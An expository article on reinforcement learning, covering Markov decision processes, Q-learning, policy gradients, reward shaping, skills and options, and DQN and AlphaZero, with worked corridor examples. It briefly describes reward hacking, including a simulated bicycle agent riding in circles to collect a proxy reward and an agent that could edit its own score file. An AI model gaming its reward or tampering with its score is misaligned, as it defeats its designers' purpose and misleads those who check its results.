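# Reinforcement learning in open-ended environments and the limits of a fixed reward

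## What reinforcement learning is, and when a reward or a world counts as fixed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The environment is everything the agent acts on, such as a chessboard and an opponent, a simulated robot's body and the floor under it, or a web browser and the sites behind it. The agent tries an action and receives a reward, and a learning rule shifts its later choices toward whatever brought higher rewards, without anyone showing it the right action.

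Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, identify trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that set the method apart. An action can affect the next situation as well as the next reward, and through that situation every later reward. Supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, instead uses examples that someone has labelled with the right answer. Such labels are hard to get when a task takes hundreds of steps and nobody knows the best action at each one.

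Before training starts, someone has to choose the rule that assigns reward and the world in which the agent earns it. Much of the field's later work studies the limits of keeping both fixed. Defining "fixed" precisely takes a little mathematics.

### The loop and its formulas

Time runs in steps. At step t the agent receives an observation and takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a reward rₜ and a new observation. The usual model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability

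p(s′, r | s, a)

for each way a step can turn out: the chance of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. The word "Markov" stands for an assumption, that this chance depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a demand on how the designer describes the state, which must include everything about the past that still matters for the future.

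The chapter's example is an office robot that collects empty cans. The agent's world has only two states, battery high and battery low. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low battery it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, it may run flat and need rescuing, which gives a reward of −3.

Often the agent cannot see the full state. For example, a robot in a building may see a door that looks like many others. A partially observable Markov decision process separates the hidden state from what the agent observes, and the best action may now depend on the whole history of observations and actions. In principle, the agent could keep a probability for every possible hidden state and update them all after each observation, but Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the exact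 computation "wildly intractable". Practical agents instead use the last few observations or a neural network with memory.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. It is written π(a | s), which means the probability of taking action a in state s. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the numbers inside it.

What training tries to maximise is the expected value of the return, the sum of rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

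Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end, and it makes a reward worth more the sooner it arrives. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Without a discount, the preference for speed can vanish. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a maze robot that receives 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and shows no improvement however long it trains. A slow escape earns the same total reward as a fast one, so the designer has given the robot no reason to hurry. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze would make faster escapes score higher.

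A value function gives the return to expect from a given point under a given policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]  and  Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Here E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. V rates a state. Q rates an action in a state, assuming that the agent follows its policy afterwards. Since the return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, the values of neighbouring states constrain each other. For the best possible policy the constraint is

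Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. This is a form of Bellman's equation.

### Learning by values: a corridor

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, turns that equation into a learning rule. After each step the agent corrects its estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

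The term in brackets is the new estimate of the action's value (the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action) minus the old estimate. The learning rate η sets how much of this difference to add to the old estimate.

Suppose a corridor of three squares has a wall at the left end and an exit at the right. Stepping through the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. η is 0.5, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and the agent walks straight to the exit each time. On the first pass, only the last step's value changes, rising from 0 to 0.5. On the second pass, the second-to-last step leads to the square where the last step is now valued at 0.5, so the second-to-last step's value becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. The last step's value then moves halfway from 0.5 to 1, reaching 0.75.

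| Value of stepping toward the exit | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After pass 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After pass 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each update looks only one step ahead, using no term for the exit and no plan of the corridor. Yet after three passes, the agent's estimates in square 1 favor heading toward a reward it will not receive until two squares later, because the value has moved back one square per pass. Murphy gives a similar corridor example with a learning rate of 1, where the estimates for the three squares go straight to 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in three episodes.

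Discounting also makes turning back worth less than going forward. From square 3, stepping out is worth 1, while stepping back leads to a square worth 0.9, so that step is worth only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If γ were 1, both steps would be worth 1, because the agent could always turn round and leave later. If γ were 0, only the final step would have any value, and the agent would have no basis for choosing a direction in the first two squares.

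### Learning by policy gradient

The other basic method leaves out the table of values and adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays an episode, and for each action it took, the learning rule asks whether things went better or worse than expected from that state. If better, the action becomes more probable there; if worse, less. In symbols, with θ for the policy's adjustable numbers and t counted from 0:

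θ ← θ + η γᵗ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The last factor is the direction to change θ that makes action aₜ more likely. The bracket is the return that followed minus a baseline b, usually an estimate of V(sₜ), and it sets the size and sign of the change. This is the REINFORCE algorithm with a baseline. The baseline does not alter the average direction of the update, but it greatly reduces the noise.

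Suppose an agent can step left or right from its first square, and a single number θ sets the probability of going right through the logistic function. θ is now 0, so that probability is 50%. The agent goes right and gets a return of 0.9, which is 0.3 above the baseline of 0.6. With a learning rate of 1, θ rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the probability of going right rises to about 54%. Each episode changes the policy only slightly, and the learned policy is the result of thousands of these updates.

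The choice of method depends partly on where the data come from. The Q-learning update needs only a state, an action, a reward and a next state, regardless of how the action was chosen, so it can use old logs. REINFORCE in its plain form needs fresh episodes from the policy it is improving. However, Murphy notes that Q-learning can diverge when a neural network replaces the table, whereas policy gradients provably reach at least a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, though sometimes slowly.

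### Exploration

Both methods learn only from what the agent has tried. Sutton and Barto describe the resulting dilemma, in which the agent must exploit actions it knows to be good in order to earn reward, but must also explore untried actions to find better ones. It fails at the task if it does only one.

The simplest compromise is the ε-greedy rule. With probability ε the agent acts at random; otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. The rule is crude because it ignores how far apart the estimates are. In Murphy's comparison, with two actions and ε at 0.1, the agent picks the apparently better action 95% of the time whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. Under Boltzmann exploration, the probability depends on the gap, so the agent picks that action close to 100% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second.

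Neither helps much when the reward is far away. If we remove the wall at the left end of the corridor and put a second exit there, ten steps from the starting square and with a reward of 10, that exit is worth 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9, at the start. This is nearly five times the 0.81 available by going right. But an agent that has already learned the right-hand route steps left only by accident, with a chance of 1 in 20 each time, and the chance of doing so ten times in a row is about one in ten trillion. The agent will in practice never find the better route, even though the reward is correct. One remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for actions the agent has seldom tried. Researchers call this kind of reward intrinsic because it comes from the agent's own record of experience and not from the task.

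### What "agent-like" means

Some of the later argument depends on how much a trained system behaves like an agent, a word people use loosely. Here, a system is "agent-like" to the extent that it pursues an outcome over many steps and adjusts when something blocks it. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness or desire. The definition is close to Sutton and Barto's idea of a "complete, interactive, goal-seeking agent", which must keep monitoring its environment because it cannot fully predict the effects of its actions.

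The corridor agent qualifies to a small extent, and it can adjust in two ways. If someone carries it back a square, it walks forward again without learning anything new, because its policy already specifies an action for every square. If someone locks the exit, pushing on it gives no reward and leaves the agent in square 3. An agent that has stopped learning will keep pushing forever. If Q-learning is still running, each failed push lowers the value of pushing by 5%, from 1 to 0.95, then to 0.90, and after the fifth push to 0.77. That is below the 0.81 for stepping back, so the agent steps back. It soon returns because the value of square 2 is still too high, but the same one-step rule then lowers that value too. Whether a trained system can get round an obstacle therefore depends on whether its policy already covers the case and, if not, whether it is still learning.

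### Three choices that people run together

An assistant that books travel online reads pages, clicks, fills in forms and buys a ticket. Its designers face three choices, and a phrase such as "trained in a fixed environment" can leave it unclear which one is meant.

A reward is fixed if the rule for calculating it stays the same throughout training, even if the amount earned varies. Suppose a travel assistant earns 1 for every confirmed booking within the traveller's budget and 0 for anything else. This reward is fixed unless the designers rewrite the rule during training, say after noticing that the assistant often books 5 a.m. departures. It also changes if the program that scores the bookings is still being trained on travellers' complaints. An exploration bonus is a borderline case, since its formula never changes but the same action earns less each time the agent repeats it.

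In either case, the standard theory places the reward outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to alter it at will. This is easy to arrange for a robot in a simulator, but if the agent is software that can edit files on the machine that keeps its score, someone has to prevent it from changing the score.

A fixed rule can also be wrong. An assistant that buys a cheap ticket for the wrong day still earns its point. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The chapter's example is a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and learns to capture them even when doing so loses the game. The chapter's advice is that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". This is sound, but it is harder to follow for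 a travel assistant, because no rules define a good trip the way the rules of chess define winning.

The second choice concerns the world. The assistant might practise in a closed environment, such as a copy of one booking site with flights, page layouts and requests that the designers drew up in advance. Shuffling these would still leave the environment closed. Murphy describes video games that generate a new level for every episode, which forces the agent to generalise, but all the levels come from one common distribution. An open-ended environment keeps presenting new things that can be learned (formal definitions differ on what that requires). The live web comes much closer to this, because sites change their checkout pages, airlines add new fees, and fraudsters put up convincing copies of real sites. Constant change is not enough to make an environment open-ended, since fares that fluctuate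 from minute to minute may offer nothing new to learn.

The third choice is between recorded and live experience. The designers could train the assistant on logs of what human travel agents clicked and what happened next. Even vast logs cannot show what would have happened if the human had clicked something else. With live experience, the assistant chooses the action and sees the result. Practice on the copied site counts as live, even though it isn't on the real internet.

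These choices are independent of one another. One company might apply a fixed reward to logs gathered from the open web. Another might let its assistant practise live on a closed copy of the web while its staff revise the reward every week.

Distinguishing the three matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the assistant strands a traveller overnight in a connecting airport. If the reward counted only price, practising on a thousand more websites would teach the assistant more ways to find cheap trips with overnight waits. If the reward did penalise overnight waits, but no page in the practice site ever marked an arrival as "next day", the training world needs correcting. The logs may have come from human agents who never chose such connections, so the assistant could only guess how they turn out. Or the airline may have changed its timetable page after training ended, and the assistant,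 which was no longer learning, kept reading it the old way.

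## The 1990s and 2000s: reward hints and reusable skills

Researchers call a reward sparse if it comes only when the agent finishes a task. Such a reward specifies the goal exactly, but the agent learns nothing from it until it has finished once by accident. An agent that steps left or right at random needs 12 steps on average to find the exit in the three-square corridor, and 10,100 in a corridor of a hundred squares. Tasks in which a mistake ends the episode are harder still. If every random step carries a 10% risk of failure, the agent survives a hundred steps about once in 38,000 attempts.

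Researchers in the 1990s worked on two remedies. One, called shaping, added small rewards along the way as hints. The other gave the agent skills that each cover many steps, so it had fewer decisions to get right.

### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent had to balance and steer toward the goal at the same time, and an untrained agent falls off long before getting near it. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning. Sarsa(λ) uses the value of the action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best available action. Sarsa(λ) also passes each correction back to earlier steps.

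In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it moved toward the goal and moving away without penalty.

The fault lay in the proxy reward, a measurable reward that stands in for what the designer wants. The learning rule itself worked, since it found a good way to collect the reward on offer. "Getting closer" is a fair proxy if the rider never turns back, but over a whole lap it rewards the rider for approaching the goal without penalizing it for moving away. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) cites the bicycle as an early case in which rewarding a means distracts the agent from the end, though in its retelling the agent circles the goal rather than the starting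 point.

### When a hint is harmless

A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form a hint must take to leave the best policy unchanged. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number. It could be minus the distance to the goal, for example. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus a bonus of

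F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discounted sum of these bonuses over an episode is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and Φ stays within bounds, the first of these shrinks to nothing as T grows, and the total bonus is −Φ(s₀). It depends on where the agent started and on nothing that it did afterwards. For the action values this means

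Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best action before is still the best action now.

The corridor shows how this bonus differs from the kind that misled the bicycle agent. Suppose the agent stands in square 3, next to the exit, with γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 for leaving. One designer adds 0.3 for every step toward the exit and nothing for steps away. Another uses a potential of −0.3 for each square of distance from the exit, so Φ is −0.9, −0.6 and −0.3 in squares 1, 2 and 3, and 0 outside.

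| Return from square 3 | No hint | 0.3 per forward step | Potential-based hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Step back once, return, leave | 0.81 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| Step back and forth for ever | 0 | 1.42 | 0.30 |

With the plain bonus, the agent does best by never leaving. The potential-based hint adds exactly 0.3 to every row, so leaving at once still earns the most. Under this hint, the first step back loses 0.24 and the next step forward earns 0.33, so a single lap gains a little, but an agent that leaves collects the same total.

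A plain bonus can also be harmless if it happens to be small enough. In this corridor, the exit remains the best choice for any bonus below about 0.27. But that limit depends on the discount, and it falls to about 0.02 when γ is 0.99. If a designer makes the agent more far-sighted, the exit may therefore no longer be the best choice, even though the bonus hasn't changed.

The guarantee holds only if the bonus uses the same γ as the agent's return and Φ depends on the state alone. If the task has an end, Φ must also be zero in the terminal state. Otherwise γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the sum, and the agent may gain by finishing in a state with high potential, even if that is a bad place to finish. A time limit that cuts the episode off while the agent is still moving can leave the same term in the sum.

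Ng and colleagues also proved that any hint outside this family may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The only exception is multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant. A designer may well know more about one particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

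Φ can change during training. Some prior knowledge does not fit into a static bonus, so *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (2002) used a simulated two-legged walker to try hints that emerged from the agent's first experiences. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds for a changing potential if each state's potential enters the sum with the value it had when the agent arrived in that state, because the terms then still cancel.

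### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof concerns the best policy, which an agent in training has not yet learned. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a potential-based hint makes the same updates as a learner that has no hint but starts with the potential added to its initial estimates. The hint therefore works like a first guess. A good guess speeds up learning, and experience can correct a bad one, though that takes extra time.

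The perfect guess would be the true value of every state. In the corridor, setting Φ to 0.81, 0.9 and 1 gives every forward step a total reward of exactly 0 and every other step a negative one, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. On large problems, potential-based hints may help only modestly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two kinds of hint on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based kind sped up learning only marginally, though its results depended much less on the size of the bonus.

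Many designers still write ordinary progress rewards and add rules by hand to stop agents from collecting them in loops. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trained agents to find their way through street-level panoramas. Agents earned a partial reward within 200 metres of the goal, which rose as they got closer. To stop them from repeatedly collecting rewards near the goal, each panorama gave this reward only once, and only if the agent was getting closer. A longer route could still earn slightly more than a shorter one, so the paper reports only the rewards for reaching the goal.

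*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) returned to the bicycle with a different safeguard. The robot earns a reward for driving at speed, but once it reaches the final zone, it earns more per step by standing there than by driving on. Every episode has the same length, so arriving earlier gives the robot more steps at the higher rate. Discounting weakens this incentive when the robot is far from the final zone (with γ at 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value), so the robot still needs the driving reward to get through the long middle of the trail.

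### Skills as longer actions

Shaping leaves the agent choosing one small step at a time. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) left the reward unchanged and let the agent choose courses of action that can last many steps. Someone travelling to a distant city decides whether to fly or drive, then whether to call a taxi, and, at a much lower level, how to move a finger to dial. The paper calls a course of action at any of these levels an option.

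An option has three parts:

- a set of states in which it may start
- a policy to follow while it runs
- a termination condition β(s), the probability that it stops on reaching state s.

One of the paper's examples is a robot's skill of docking with its battery charger. The skill can start wherever the charger is in sight. Its policy steers the robot toward the charger, and it stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. The policy doesn't need to cover other buildings, because the skill can't start there. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step, so the agent can compare "step left" with "go and recharge" in the same table.

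The agent learns values for options in almost the same way as for actions. Suppose option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and stops in s′. Then

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + η [r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)],

where r is the discounted reward collected on the way. The only change is γᵏ in place of γ, which accounts for the time the option took. In the corridor, an option "walk to the exit" that starts in square 1 lasts three steps and collects 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. With η at 0.5, its value rises from 0 to 0.405 after a single run. In the step-by-step version, the value of going right from square 1 had reached only 0.253 after four passes.

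### The four rooms

The paper's main illustration is a grid of four rooms, with a one-cell hallway between each neighbouring pair. The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds two times in three, and otherwise the agent slips in one of the other three directions. Sutton and colleagues gave the agent eight extra options, two per room, each of which takes it from anywhere in the room to one of the room's two hallways.

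They tested planning first. The agent has an accurate model of what each option does, and it computes values in sweeps over the grid without moving. Slips make the length of a walk uncertain, so the model weights each possible arrival by γ raised to the number of steps. Suppose the goal hallway is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the walk to it takes five steps half the time and seven the other half. The option is then worth 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.53, which the agent can compute in one sweep. If the agent is a room further away and the first leg has the same timing, a second sweep gives the square of that value, about 0.29.

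In the experiment with a goal in a hallway, planning with single moves spread accurate values outward by one cell per sweep, so most cells still had a value of zero after two sweeps. With the hallway options, the first sweep gave accurate values throughout the rooms next to the goal, and the second sweep gave the agent an optimal policy for the whole grid.

That goal suited the options because they already led to it. The next experiment put the goal in the middle of a room, where no hallway option stops. Hallway options alone could not solve this version, so the agent also planned with single moves. For two sweeps, the values spread cell by cell. Once they reached a hallway, they began to spread room by room, and by the fourth sweep they were close to correct everywhere.

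Learning by trial and error gave similar results. Agents with hallway options reached the goal much faster, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, agents that had only hallway options did worse than the others in the long run, because the best they could do was walk between hallways until a slip happened to land them on the goal.

Planning is fast in this example because Sutton and colleagues used knowledge of the building to choose the hallways as subgoals and supplied both the walking policies and the models. They also warn that extra options can slow planning down, and cite an earlier result in which this happened because the initial values were too high.

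An agent should also be able to stop using a skill when a better choice appears. At every step, the paper's agent compares the value of continuing its current option with the value of stopping and choosing again, and it interrupts the option if stopping has the higher value. This makes it more agent-like in the sense used here, because it can abandon a plan partway through when the plan is no longer the best choice.

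### Why learned skills collapse

Later work tried to have agents find their own skills. The option-critic architecture, which Bacon, Harb and Precup published in 2017, starts with untrained options. It uses policy gradients to learn each option's policy and stopping rule from the task reward, along with a policy for choosing between options. The designer sets the number of options but doesn't specify hallways or other subgoals.

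Unless something in training prevents it, such skills tend to shrink to single steps, or one grows to cover the whole task. They shrink because training makes a skill more likely to stop in a state where its value is below the average value of the skills the agent would choose there. Suppose one skill is worth 0.80 in some state and another is worth 0.81. An agent that always picks the best skill gains 0.01 by switching, so training pushes the first skill to stop, even if the gap is only an error in the estimates. Since no skill can be worth more than the best one, training never pushes this agent's skills to continue. After enough training, the agent may choose again at every step, as if it had no skills.

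Swelling happens when one option's network is flexible enough to do everything. If the agent favours that option early, the option gets the most practice and improves fastest, so the agent picks it even more often.

Both outcomes can earn the highest possible return. Sutton and colleagues pointed out that an agent can ultimately do as well with single actions as with options. Skills can speed up learning and planning or be reused on another task, but the return on the present task measures neither benefit. Harb, Bacon, Klissarov and Precup proposed a partial remedy in 2018, a "deliberation cost" subtracted from the agent's reward each time it switches options. This makes skills last longer, but someone has to set the size of the penalty. Skills still shrink if it is too small, and the agent keeps following a skill it should have dropped if it is too large.

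Manager–worker methods fix the division of labour in advance. Dayan and Hinton introduced the idea in the early 1990s as feudal reinforcement learning, where a manager sets subgoals and rewards a worker for reaching them, whether or not this helps with the overall task. In FeUdal Networks (Vezhnevets et al., 2017), the manager is a neural network that picks a direction in a learned representation of the state, and the worker gets extra reward for moving that way over the next several steps. The worker's reward therefore changes whenever the manager picks a new direction, although the task reward stays fixed.

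This makes the manager's old experience misleading, because an instruction that failed last week might succeed now that the worker has improved. In 2018, Nachum and colleagues addressed this by replacing each instruction in the stored experience with one that would make the current worker act as the earlier one did. A year later, Nachum and another group of colleagues studied why such hierarchies help. On simulated walking and navigation tasks, they traced most of the benefit to better exploration, and agents without a hierarchy got similar results when they explored in a similar way. This weakens the case for hierarchy on those tasks, but it leaves open whether skills help when an agent carries them from one task to the next.

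*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 overview by Klissarov and colleagues, covers skills learned from live experience, learned from recorded data, or proposed by language models. It presents hierarchy as a promising way to build agents that can explore, plan and learn in open-ended environments, but concludes that the field lacks a clear account of what makes a skill good or which problems benefit from searching for skills. In the four rooms, reaching a hallway was an obviously useful skill, but a web browser or a code repository has no floor plan to suggest which skills would be useful.

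### The best reward for a limited agent

Potential-based shaping treats the designer's reward as correct and protects it. In 2009 Singh, Lewis and Barto asked a different question in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They separated the designer's own measure of success, F, from the reward r on which the agent trains, and looked for

r* = argmax E[F(h)],

where the maximum runs over possible rewards r, and h is everything that happens in the agent's lifetime when it learns from r. The average covers chance and the range of environments the agent might meet. This is the optimal reward problem. If F is itself one of the candidate rewards, the best candidate scores at least as well as F.

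An agent that always acted perfectly on its reward would gain nothing from the search, because training on F would already give the highest F. Real agents have short lives, limited memory and a limited planning horizon. For example, if an agent in square 1 of the corridor looks only two steps ahead, every plan it considers is worth 0 because the exit is three steps away, so it has no reason to go right. With the bonus built from the true values, it heads straight for the exit. The bonus doesn't change the best policy, but this agent could not find that policy without it.

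Singh and colleagues found larger departures in small grid worlds. In one, F counted only the time the agent spent not hungry, but the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. They searched through many candidate reward functions, and the best one also took thirst into account. In another world, boxes began to contain food only halfway through the agent's life. The best reward function there rewarded the agent for opening boxes from the start, so it was already in the habit when the food appeared.

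The box-opening reward would look like a mistake to anyone who read it as the designer's goal. It also works well only for a particular learner in a particular range of worlds. The designer would need a different reward for an agent that learned faster, or for a world where the boxes stayed empty.

Testing candidate rewards one by one soon becomes too slow. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng and colleagues learned the reward by gradient instead. In the inner loop of their method, an agent starts with a random policy and trains for a lifetime of many episodes on a reward that a neural network produces. The outer loop computes how a small change to the reward network would have changed the agent's updates and, through them, the task reward it collected over its lifetime. It then adjusts the network to increase that total. Researchers call the outer loop's gradient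 a meta-gradient because it is calculated through the agent's learning process.

The reward network has a memory of the agent's whole lifetime, so it can reward the same action differently early and late in that lifetime. In one grid world, the goal was invisible and its location changed only between lifetimes. The network learned to reward the agent for searching unvisited places until it found the goal, and then for returning there. A hand-written exploration bonus would have rewarded only the searching. In another world, two objects swapped values at regular intervals. The network learned to discourage the agent from committing fully to the better object shortly before a swap, which made it easier for the agent to change course afterwards.

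The learned rewards also helped agents whose actions had different effects, and agents that used Q-learning instead of policy gradients. A copied policy would have failed if the actions for "left" and "right" were swapped, but a reward for reaching a place would still apply. However, the experiments used small grid worlds, and the reward network needed training over many lifetimes in related tasks before it was useful. Throughout training, the outer loop evaluated the network using a task reward that the researchers had written.

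## 2013–2019: agents that master games with fixed scores

A computer game's scoring rule provides a ready-made reward. Games also run quickly, and an agent can lose a million times without harming anyone. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers used games to test how far reinforcement learning could go once neural networks replaced tables of values. By 2019, trained agents had beaten the best existing programs at chess and the world champions at the team game Dota 2, but the standard methods had failed for years at an old platform game called *Montezuma's Revenge*.

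### The deep Q-network

The corridor agent kept a table with one row of values per square. An Atari 2600 console draws a screen of 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, so no table could list every possible screen. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, a London laboratory, replaced the table with a neural network. Its input is the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output is one estimated value for each joystick action. It takes four screens because a single one would not show which way a ball is moving. The researchers called the result a deep Q-network, or DQN.

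The learning rule is still Q-learning. For each step, training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared error

(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))².

Table entries can be corrected separately, but a network uses the same weights for every screen, so correcting one estimate also changes others, including the one used to compute the target. Suppose a network has a single adjustable weight w, currently 1, and values one square at w and the next at 2w. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0. With γ at 0.9, the target for stepping from the first square to the second is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. This is more than w, so the update raises w, which also raises the target. If the agent trains only on this step, the estimate grows without limit.

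More varied data fixes the problem in this toy case. Leaving the second square ends the episode, so that step has a target of 0. If the agent practises both steps equally, w shrinks toward the correct value.

DQN gets varied training data from a replay memory. The agent plays with the ε-greedy rule and stores every step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. After each step, it trains on a random batch of 32 from the latest million steps. Training on fresh steps alone would keep biasing the network toward its recent behaviour, because consecutive screens are nearly identical and an agent that currently favours moving left sees mostly the left side of the screen. Random draws spread the training over many past situations, and the agent can learn from each step more than once.

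The 2015 version of DQN, described in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, *Nature*), added a target network, a copy of the Q-network that supplies the max Q(s′, a′) term and stays frozen between periodic refreshes. In the toy case with only one kind of step, w could then grow to at most 1.8 times its old value before the next refresh. This slows the runaway but doesn't stop it. DQN has no proof of convergence, though it trained stably in practice. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported that switching off the replay memory made performance much worse.

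The 2013 agent beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and an expert human on three. The 2015 agent played 49 games, with the same network design and settings for each, and beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43. On 29 games it got more than 75% of the way from a random player's score to a professional games tester's. In *Breakout* it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so the ball would bounce behind it and knock out bricks from the back.

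An average over games hides large differences. On the same scale, DQN's 2013 scores were 560% in *Breakout* (168 points against the human's 31) and about 6% in *Seaquest* (1,705 against 28,010). *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which replays some stored steps more often than others, beat ordinary DQN on 41 of 49 games. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set.

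Even in these games, Mnih and colleagues trained the agent on a proxy for the game's score. Because point values vary so much between games, they counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 during training. This made learning easier, but the agent couldn't tell a 10-point target from a 100-point one, and the researchers noted that this could affect how well it played.

### AlphaZero's cycle of search and self-play

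In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level at backgammon through self-play, training against current or past copies of itself. Similar attempts at chess and Go were less successful. According to Mnih and colleagues, many researchers came to think that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice help the program explore.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go in 2016, had begun by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described, started from random play and knew only the rules. It combines a neural network with a search. For a position s, the network computes

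(p, v) = f(s),

where p gives each move a probability and v estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Before each move, the program simulates many continuations of the game. Each simulation favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that few simulations have tried so far. The program scores the position at the end of each simulation with the network's value estimate, v. The share of simulations that began with each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from π.

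Suppose the network gives a knight move 60% and a pawn move 40%. The search finds that the knight gets trapped four moves later, so it spends 80 of 100 simulations on the pawn move, and π is 20% and 80%. The program plays both sides this way to the end of the game and records the result z. It then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the estimate v toward the actual result. If v was 0.2 and the game was won, this term is 0.64. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search. In the example, it drops from 0.84 to 0.50 once p matches π. The last term keeps the weights small. Next time, the network's initial probability for the knight move will be closer to the search's, so the search can use its simulations on deeper problems. Training thus teaches the network to reproduce the search's improvements without searching.

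The only reward is a single number at the end of the game. This is enough to learn from because search gives a training target for every move, and because an opponent of equal strength makes wins and losses about equally common.

Silver and colleagues trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In 100-game matches, it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and won 60 and lost 40 against an earlier version of itself at Go. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

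Chess programmers objected that a fixed minute per move and a small memory had handicapped Stockfish. For its fuller report in *Science* in 2018, DeepMind gave Stockfish more memory and tournament time limits, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

AlphaZero's method was general, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The search also needs a perfect simulator to compute the result of each move. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero partly removed this requirement by learning its own model of what matters for planning, and it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi.

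### Montezuma's Revenge

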